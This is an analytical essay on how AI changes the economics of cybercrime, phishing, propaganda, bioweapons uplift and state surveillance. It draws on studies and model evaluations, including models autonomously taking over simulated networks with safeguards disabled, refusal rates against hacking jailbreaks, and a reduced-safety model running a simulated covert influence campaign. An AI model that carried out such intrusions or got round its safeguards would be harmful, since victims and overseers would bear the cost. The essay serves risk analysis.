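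Criminals can also use unreliable tools that a legitimate business would reject. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10 per cent of attacks fail because the model invented a flaw, the attacker loses about 10 per cent of the value. A bank would have to switch off software that invented 10 per cent of its transactions. Criminals may therefore adopt a new model sooner than legitimate businesses do.

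### An experiment with tailored emails

Herley's examples of non-scalable attacks include spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a deceptive email to a particular recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI had made spear phishing scalable. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and explained the real purpose afterwards. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups and recorded who clicked on a link.

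In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked. The click rate was 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, and the same for emails that an AI system wrote, without human help, after researching each recipient online. When a person could correct the AI system's work, the rate was 56 per cent. The system's research was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the participants, and in 4 per cent of cases it profiled the wrong person.

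The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. The automated version cost about 4 cents per email in model fees.

To estimate profit, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136. They had no reliable figure for how often a click leads to a loss, so they borrowed rates from lawful online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale and the median is 2.35 per cent. They valued the attacker's time at either American or Russian wages. With the median rate and the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, their assumptions give these figures:

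| | Human expert | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost per email, including labour | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Successes needed to break even | 1 in 50 | 1 in 960 |
| Estimated successes | 1 in 79 | 1 in 79 |

The two methods deceive people equally often, but the human expert loses about $1 per email, while the automated system makes $1.58. Under these assumptions, the automated attacker does not need to pick out rich or gullible recipients, because the average recipient is profitable.

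The attacker must still build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. They calculate that an attacker would have to reach 10,213 people to recover that sum at the median rate, 2,859 at the highest and 54,123 at the lowest. If AI also made the system cheaper to build, these numbers would fall in proportion. With a set-up cost of $1,000, about 630 people would be enough at $1.58 per email, so even a fairly small employer could be a worthwhile target.

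These profit figures are probably too high. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and that the largest profits may last only until people adapt. Each group had about 25 members, so the true click rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower than measured. The participants had also signed up to receive emails, unlike most people criminals contact.

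The estimate also puts the human experts at a disadvantage, because it counts half an hour of their work for every recipient, even though in the experiment they sent the same email to everyone in their group. Spread over 25 people, half an hour of work costs about 11 cents per recipient, which would have made the human method profitable as well. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse in a larger and more varied population. If they are right, automation helps most where recipients have little in common, which is also where individual research used to cost too much.

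The experiment used models from 2024, so its click rates are now mainly of historical interest. Newer click rates are hard to obtain because testing deceptive emails on real targets raises ethical problems. For that reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants how suspicious AI-written emails looked to them and did not measure clicks.

### What an attack costs in late 2026

Carlini and colleagues' 2025 judgement that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws is out of date. It had led them to expect that AI would matter mainly for easy flaws in obscure products and for tailoring attacks on a large scale. In April 2026 Carlini said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, than in the rest of his life (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds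 necessary to me*). When Anthropic asked the model to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded 181 times, while an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured what it costs to break into an entire network. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved this range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

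In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median cost of a completed run was $168, which would buy less than three hours of an engineer's work at the wage Heiding and colleagues assumed. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model more initial access than the designers intended. The $168 therefore covers only the computing for one run under these conditions, and a criminal's total cost would be higher.

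Safeguards add to the effort an attack takes. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricts and monitors accounts it considers high-risk. A criminal who uses the public version therefore has to spend time getting round refusals and may lose the account.

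Defenders raise the cost of a successful attack by making some attempts fail. If one attempt in ten succeeded against real companies, each success would cost $1,680 in computing, and if one in a hundred did, it would cost $16,800. An attacker who expects a large ransom might still pay the higher figure, but it would rule out most small firms as targets. The institute's test doesn't show which figure is closer, because nobody was defending the network.

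*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives some idea of how much an attack's success depends on its target. In tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges graded hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top grade. The best-protected systems were therefore still out of its reach in September 2026, although the tests did not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, without waiting for more realistic tests, told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

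In the break-even model, preparation costs have changed the most since 2025. Carlini and colleagues had to check the flaws by hand and could not get a model to build working exploits. Models now do both, so much of the remaining labour cost in the formula is now a computing cost. The institute's test does not measure how much an attacker would earn per victim, which depends partly on how hard it is to cash out.

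### Who becomes able to attack

AI could increase the number of criminals as well as help existing ones. Garg and Dev (2024) predicted this early on in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*. They reasoned that AI makes cybercrime less technically demanding and more profitable, which should attract newcomers and let existing gangs branch out into other kinds of crime. Their position paper has no data, but its point about gangs is useful because an increase in one type of attack may come from experienced criminals who used to do something else.

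The security writer Bruce Schneier gave a different reason to worry about newcomers in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026). He distinguishes skill, which a person has to learn, from ability, which a tool can supply. For most of history, people needed the skill to have the ability. Computers began to change that, first by letting novices known as "script kiddies" attack systems with programs other people had written. AI separates skill from ability much further, because a model can carry out an attack with little direction.

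Schneier argues that long training in a skill also instils a moral code and brings people into a profession with norms. Any doctor knows how to poison a patient, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, but he thinks their training is why so few of them use this knowledge to kill. Someone who gets the same ability from an AI model goes through none of this. If Schneier is right, the conduct of today's experts is a poor guide to how people who rely on AI for these abilities will behave.

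The essay gives no data on how training affects conduct, and murderous doctors may be rare for other reasons. One reader replied that medical and engineering schools select people as well as shaping them. A would-be poisoner must hide dangerous impulses for years from teachers who tend to fail students they distrust, and impulsive people seldom last that long. Whether training reforms dangerous people or excludes them, an AI model that replaces the training removes the barrier, so the choice of explanation makes little difference to a forecast of how many attacks to expect.

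Other readers objected that few people want to do serious harm, and that those who do can already find a way. Advice on poisons, for instance, has long been available in libraries. The two claims in this objection affect the forecast differently.

The number of attackers can increase greatly even if few people are willing to attack. Suppose 100,000 people are able to carry out some attack and one in 10,000 of them is willing, which makes ten attackers. If AI makes 100 million people able to do it and the same share is willing, there are 10,000 attackers, a thousand times as many.

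The claim that determined people can already find a way is stronger, because if it is true, the newly able are less willing to attack than the old experts. People who want to attack have the strongest reason to learn how or to buy the tools. If all of them have already done so, the 100 million include no new attackers and the number stays at ten. Schneier's argument implies the opposite, that willingness is more common among the untrained. The number of new attackers depends on how many people want to attack but cannot, which neither Schneier nor the readers estimate.

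Making attacks easier will probably draw more new attackers to fraud than to mass violence. Many people want more money, and fraud becomes more tempting as it becomes easier and more profitable. Few people want to kill or to sabotage a power station, and making such attacks easier does little to create the wish. But a single successful act of mass violence can do so much harm that even a few new attackers would matter.

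Another reader argued that the number of novices does not matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This is plausible when many attackers use the same tool against a well-protected system, but less so for a product that nobody has bothered to attack before, because its defences may never have stopped anyone.

How soon newcomers gain the ability depends on which models they can get. Schneier expects company safeguards to delay them only briefly, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, and run it unsupervised. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, though Schneier describes them as just as good. A later evaluation found a smaller gap. The institute cautions that these results do not show whether open-weight models will match the more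 recent jump that began with Mythos Preview. If the gap stays below 10 months, however, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available without safeguards before the end of 2027. A newcomer with such a model would still lack the partners who help established criminals turn stolen access into money.

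## Which limits remain when AI makes one step cheap

The best objection to forecasts of AI-driven harm is that harmful activity also depends on inputs that cheaper computing may not supply, such as partners who can turn stolen access into money. As long as a shortage of one of these inputs is what limits the activity, making other inputs cheaper changes little.

### How much one cheap step can add

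Suppose offenders can buy as much as they like of every other input at its present price. If the step that AI automates makes up 30 per cent of the total cost, making it free cuts the total by 30 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, volume then rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times its earlier level. Better AI cannot push volume any higher through that step, because the step already costs nothing. In general, when a step that makes up a share s of the cost becomes free and the elasticity is h:

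new volume ÷ old volume = (1 − s)^(−h)

| Share of cost that becomes free | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Very large increases therefore require AI to take over nearly all of an activity. The formula also implies that making a step free raises volume more if other steps are already free. If a second step that also made up 30 per cent of the original cost becomes free, 40 per cent of that cost remains. At an elasticity of 1, volume then rises from 1.4 to 2.5 times its original level, so extrapolating from the first step would underestimate the effect of the second.

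Some inputs are hard to buy at any price. Suppose each fraud needs one stolen account and one person to move the money, and a gang has 10,000 accounts but only 100 such people. It can carry out only 100 frauds, even if it doubles its accounts. Most real cases probably lie between this one and one where offenders can hire as many people as they need at the same fee. Offenders compete for the scarce people and bid up their fees, so part of the saving from cheaper accounts goes to those fees instead of more frauds.

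The formula covers only people who could already complete every step, not newcomers for whom AI makes the whole activity possible.

### Moving stolen money

In bank fraud, the scarce input may be people willing to move money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer this from the way American bank customers are protected. Federal rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly, and the bank must cover the rest. If customers could easily make untraceable, irreversible transfers, a dishonest one could move savings to a second account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse any transfer that requires only a password, so a thief with a stolen password cannot keep the money without someone else to move it.

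Thieves get around this by recruiting a money mule, often with a false offer of work from home. In one of the paper's examples, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule ends up $8,100 in debt, the same amount the thief gained.

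Stolen banking passwords were more plentiful than money mules, the people who moved the stolen money. One network of infected computers yielded 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled a single transfer. At that rate, using every password from this network alone would have required about 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle.

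Criminals offered passwords for sale at 5 per cent of the account balance or less, which left at least 95 per cent for whoever could empty the account. If that price reflects the password's share of the cost of a fraud, and each 1 per cent fall in cost increases fraud by 1 per cent, making passwords free would increase fraud by only about 5 per cent.

*Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that in 2007 the four largest American financial firms together attracted less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks, while PayPal attracted 40 per cent. One of the four, Fidelity, protected its accounts with only a username and password, but its customers rarely sent money to strangers, so it was hard for thieves to get money out. The paper concludes that slightly fewer stolen accounts would not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, a slight increase in stolen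 accounts would not lead to more fraud.

This evidence is indirect because the prices came from advertisements on criminal forums, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. They limited their claims to American consumers' bank accounts. The figures predate the wide use of cryptocurrency, so they cannot show whether mules are still the limiting step.

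AI could make money mules easier to find, because gangs recruit them by sending persuasive messages. But banks freeze accounts that receive fraudulent transfers, so a gang still needs a steady supply of new mules, however easily it can write to them.

Criminals may find it easier to change their method than to recruit more mules. The American guarantee covers transfers that the customer did not authorise, so it generally does not protect a victim whom a fraudster talks into sending the money. Ransomware gangs have victims pay them directly in cryptocurrency. Both methods replace mules with more persuasion or more break-ins, which AI makes easier. Fraud as a whole can therefore grow even if the shortage of mules still limits password theft.

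There are signs that AI is replacing some criminal partners. According to the Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, cybercriminals used to specialise in one phase of an attack, such as breaking in, writing malicious software or extracting data. Its main example of this changing is FunkSec, a group with apparently limited technical skill that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang in 2024. The security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. But these specialists all do their work before anyone cashes out, so the example does not show that AI has made it easier to move money.

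### The audience's attention

Propaganda still needs an audience, even when AI can write it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making text easier to produce would increase the spread of false claims only if people wanted more of them than they could find. They saw little sign of this unmet demand. False claims were already abundant and free, yet most people saw few of them, and a small minority who sought them out accounted for much of the consumption. They also doubted that more convincing or more personal content would change much.

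The strength of this argument depends on how readers find articles. Suppose that one article in 1,000 is propaganda and people read at random. If propagandists publish ten times as much, the share rises to about one in 100, and propaganda's readership rises almost tenfold. But if the only readers are people who look for propaganda and already have more than they can read, publishing ten times as much adds no readers. Simon, Altay and Mercier believe that the real audience is closer to the second case. Social media feeds make this less clear-cut, because they also show people posts they did not look for.

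AI may help propagandists compete for attention as well as produce text. It can run accounts that pose as ordinary members of an online group, reply to people individually, and like or share a post until a platform shows it more widely. Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a version with reduced safety training did better on this test than the earlier Opus 5, though slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Models can therefore do more of a campaign than the writing. But a simulation has no real audience, so the score does not measure whether people would pay attention, and neither does the number of articles a propaganda site publishes.

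Limited attention also protects only people who are free to ignore a message. A voter can scroll past a post, but a planning officer has to read every objection, and a court has to deal with every claim. This may be why text that AI makes easy to produce has caused more visible trouble for councils and courts than for the general public.

### Laboratory skill

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill and materials. Of these, AI most readily supplies the knowledge. Two trials from February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

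In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure.

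The laboratory trial produced a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked without a teacher on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A later analysis that pooled results across tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

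The gain was fourfold at the computer and perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory, as one would expect if AI eased the shortage of knowledge, leaving hands-on skill as the main limit. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

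The trial still helps rule out very large effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such studies be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, giving a fivefold increase as an example. The upper end of the laboratory estimate is 2.62, so a fivefold effect was unlikely with mid-2025 models.

Later work suggests that a lack of manual skill explained less of the failure than it first appeared. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' AI conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with planning decisions that could be made at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who reached that stage chose the right materials. Only 12 went on to finish, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work. But the notebooks showed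 that only 29 of the 60 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice.

Of those 29 people, 12 finished, a success rate of 41 per cent. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. Part of the limit the trial measured has therefore already weakened.

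*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, distinguishes basic laboratory technique from the judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They say the technique takes days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while the judgement takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basics. Many people have these skills, and American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

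The trial gives some reason to doubt that novices learn so quickly. After eight weeks of unsupervised work, only about one participant in 17 had completed the core tasks. But if Jia and colleagues are right about how common these skills are, something other than skill must keep attacks rare, because very few people with the skills have ever attempted one. Trained biologists may be limited mainly by whether they are willing to attack, though a lack of skill still stops some untrained people.

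Automation could also replace the user's manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and direct the equipment that runs them. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and handled some breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or show that a novice could do dangerous work. If such laboratories become common, the operator will supply the skill instead of the customer, and access to the laboratory will become the next limit.

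None of these results measures how hard it is to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, so even a much higher completion rate would not have shown that a novice could set up or supply a laboratory.

Expertise remains a limit for weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace rare expert talent, which the card calls "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

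### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this contrast between known and new work into a general model. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, which means that the AI cannot predict what its user would want. The user has to make those decisions and must also check the AI's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces. If each kind of work grows in proportion to the task:

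human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here c_v, c_c and c_d are the human effort per decision needed to check, correct and divide the work. Better AI lowers these numbers, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort. People become unnecessary only if all four terms fall to zero.

The maximum gain follows Amdahl's law, the computing rule for how much a program speeds up when extra processors share part of its work. If 10 per cent of the work has to stay with a person, the whole task can be done at most ten times as fast. The calculation is the same as in the cost table at an elasticity of 1, with human effort in place of money. The model therefore predicts large gains in routine work and small ones in new work.

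Liang does not find this entirely reassuring. Carrying out known cyberattacks or misusing known biology is mostly routine work, so the bottleneck would slow research into new weapons far more than it would slow the use of existing ones. The model also leaves out physical work, which can limit an activity even when AI makes all the decisions.

The evidence for the model is limited. Liang's simulations show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The real-world figures come mostly from 2025 coding tools, which solved 65 to 75 per cent of one set of routine problems but only 19 to 21 per cent of a set of longer, less familiar ones. These tools and scores are out of date.

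Some newer results fit the prediction. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to decide what the laboratory should do next. The best agent met 41 per cent of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. The test covered 20 decisions, and each agent attempted each only once. In November, the evaluation group METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

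Other results fit less well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model solved two open problems in black hole physics, which is new work by ordinary standards.

Liang allows for exceptions of this kind, since human effort need not grow with the task when a person can state the whole goal briefly and a machine can check the result. Whether anyone can check an answer may therefore predict AI's success better than whether the work is new. Many criminal goals are easy to state and check, since it is clear whether an exploit worked or a payment arrived. The OpenAI models that took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network had to find a way in that its designers had not planted, and they did so without human help. The novelty bottleneck thus protects less against new cyberattacks than against new biological weapons, because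 checking a biological result takes physical experiments.

Offenders can also skip much of the human checking built into the model. An AI system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error in only 37 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in about one attempt in 170. Liang concludes that people have to keep checking the work, but fraudsters can tolerate unreliable tools. In Heiding and colleagues' figures, automated scam emails broke even at one success in 960, so at a similar cost per attempt, a scheme that succeeded once in 170 attempts would still be profitable. Checking matters more to someone planning an attack in which a single failure could alert the police.

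### Finding the limit that binds

Anyone who claims that AI will or will not increase a harmful activity should be able to say which constraint currently limits it, whether AI relaxes that constraint, and which constraint would limit it next. Prices give some indication of the current constraint, because plentiful inputs sell cheaply, as stolen passwords did. Failed attempts can also help identify it if someone examines closely where they failed. In the laboratory trial, closer examination suggested that much of the difficulty first attributed to bench work lay in planning.

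When AI eases one limit on harmful activity, the next-tightest limit determines how far the volume can rise. The table shows how many frauds a month each input would allow a hypothetical fraud ring to commit if no other input were scarce.

| Input | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to possible victims | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Staff time to talk to people who reply | 200 | 100,000 |
| People to move the money | 500 | 500 |

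Before AI, staff time limits the ring to 200 frauds a month. With AI, the ring can hold 500 times as many conversations, but it commits only 500 frauds a month, 2.5 times as many as before, because it runs out of people to move the money. A forecaster who considered only staff time would have expected a 500-fold increase, while one who believed that money movers had always been the limit would have expected no increase.

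If the ring later persuades its victims to pay in cryptocurrency, it will no longer need money movers. With enough victims, it could then go from 500 frauds a month to 100,000 without any further progress in AI. Before AI, the same change would have made no difference because the ring had the staff for only 200 frauds a month. A small increase in fraud in the first years after AI arrives may therefore mean that one remaining limit is keeping a great deal of capacity unused.

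## Surveillance and military targeting when staff time stops being the limit

The break-even point explains little about how much police forces, intelligence agencies and armies do, because their operations don't have to pay for themselves. Their activity depends on budgets, orders and available staff. A police unit with enough officers to follow three suspects at once follows three, even if it would like to follow thirty. If a new tool does most of the tracking, the same unit can follow all thirty without a bigger budget or a change in the law. An agency that spends a fixed sum on tracking therefore behaves as if its elasticity were 1, until it runs out of people it wants to follow.

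The best-known statement of this point comes from the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence. All nine justices agreed that the tracking was a search. Five relied on the physical act of attaching the device, while Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four, considered how easy the device had made long-term tracking.

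Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every journey. Alito concluded that four weeks of tracking violated that expectation when police were investigating most offences, but that a short period would not. He did not say where the line fell between them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, agreed that long-term tracking violated the expectation.

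### The cost of following one person

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow one suspect around the clock. They put an agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and assumed that secretly following a car takes five agents in separate vehicles.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
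|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Following a suspect around the clock with five cars, one agent in each, takes 3,360 hours of agents' time over 28 days. A beeper, which is a transmitter that agents hide in a car or a package and follow from a few miles away, cuts the team from five to two, but those two still have to drive behind the suspect day and night. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and an hour to remove, so 28 days of tracking takes four hours of agents' time.

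GPS devices allow the same number of agents to carry out far more pursuits. A hundred agents who each work 2,600 hours a year would have time for about 77 four-week pursuits by car, or 65,000 with GPS devices.

Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal test based on their figures. They argue that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The test fits the cases they set out to explain. In the 1980s the Supreme Court ruled that police use of beepers on public roads was not a search, and a beeper costs well over a tenth as much as a five-car pursuit. GPS tracking over 28 days costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper.

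They concede that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It can also miss cumulative cost reductions, because they compare each technique only with the previous generation of technology. If two successive techniques each cut costs to a fifth, surveillance would become 25 times cheaper without either one reaching the threshold.

The estimates cover collecting location data but not reading it. If an agent spends an hour a day reading each suspect's GPS record, each four-week operation takes 32 hours instead of four, and the hundred agents can manage about 8,100 a year instead of 65,000. In that example, the time spent reading limits the number of operations. GPS devices and phone records removed most of the labour of following people before language models existed, and AI can now take over much of the reading.

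### Courts as a replacement for lost limits

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that courts respond to such changes by trying to preserve the existing balance of power between the police and the public. As the Duke Center for Firearms Law explains in *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020), the theory holds that judges strengthen Fourth Amendment protection when technology makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, and weaken it when technology makes evidence much harder to obtain.

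The Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits this account. Phone companies record which mast each phone connects to, and police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a company to hand over seven days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search and repeated Alito's point that long pursuits used to be "difficult and costly" and therefore rare. It also saw a new danger in phone records. Police with a GPS device have to choose a suspect before they start tracking, but phone companies record everybody's movements, so police can choose a suspect later and look up where that person has been.

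Alito (2018) dissented in *Carpenter v. United States*. He argued that making a company produce its own records is not a search, since no officer enters a home or goes through anyone's papers. He shared the Court's concern about technology but warned that the ruling would obstruct legitimate investigations and produce "a blizzard of litigation". A judge can therefore accept that a practical limit once protected privacy without having to replace it with a constitutional one. In *Jones*, Alito had suggested that legislation might be the best remedy.

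Kerr has called equilibrium-adjustment the Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. Critics doubt that it gives judges much guidance. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the result depends on which past balance a judge chooses to restore. Slobogin's example is a 2001 case in which police pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect the heat of lamps used for growing marijuana. The Court called this a search and said it was preserving the privacy of the founding era. Slobogin replied that eighteenth-century houses were heated by fires and anyone on the road could see from the smoke which rooms were warm, so restoring the old balance would have let the police use the imager.

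Slobogin also argued that Kerr's theory could accommodate either outcome in Jones, which the Court had not yet decided, and that it fits some earlier rulings badly. In the 1970s, for instance, the Court denied Fourth Amendment protection to bank records and lists of dialled phone numbers, although these gave police far more information than any colonial constable could have gathered. People who have read about police states may also want more protection from data collection than their ancestors did, which a theory that only restores an old balance cannot provide.

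Kerr's reply, *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), argued that judges can start from the position just before the technology changed and need not look back to the eighteenth century. This makes the theory easier to apply, but it allows protection to erode gradually, as the tenfold test does. If courts let a modest loss of privacy stand, the next case starts from the reduced level.

The lawyer Scott Greenfield, whom Blackman (2011) quotes in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article*, argued that the balance should be between police and citizens, not police and criminals, because innocent people are searched too and courts seldom hear from them. He added that a handful of judges decide what counts as balanced. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose views Bankston and Soltani discuss, doubted that the theory works when one technology helps both sides, such as mobile phones, which help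 criminals coordinate and help police locate them. He proposed a numerical test, that solving a crime should take about as long on average as it used to.

Courts can also be slow to replace practical limits. Kerr thinks good adjustment depends on this delay, because judges need to see how a technology works before they regulate it. But police can adopt a tool widely in the meantime. In one survey of more than 70 law enforcement agencies, 83 per cent were using GPS to track suspects by the year of the Jones ruling.

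### Bulk data on citizens in 2026

The Supreme Court's most recent ruling on location data, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), shows the same delay. It concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine, obtained two hours of movements for each, and then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

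The Court held by six votes to three that obtaining this location data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. The government argued that such a short extract revealed little, but the majority answered that the police could choose those two hours from a record of all a user's movements. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, usually to within 20 metres, compared with about 101 times a day for the phone-mast records in Carpenter. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

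Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government, arguing that Carpenter did not protect Chatrie because he had chosen to switch on Location History. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to do so without explaining how much it would record. Kerr's argument was about voluntary choice, not the balance of power, but the disagreement shows that the general theory settles little in a difficult case.

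Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police needed a judge's approval for each one, but that did not keep the number low. Preparing an application takes some work, but far less than interviewing witnesses to find everyone who passed a building on a given afternoon. Part of the growth must have come from police forces learning that the method existed. The practice ended because Google changed its design. In July 2025 the company began to store Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these requests. The Supreme Court ruled nearly a year later, and Justice Alito complained in his dissent that the procedure was already obsolete.

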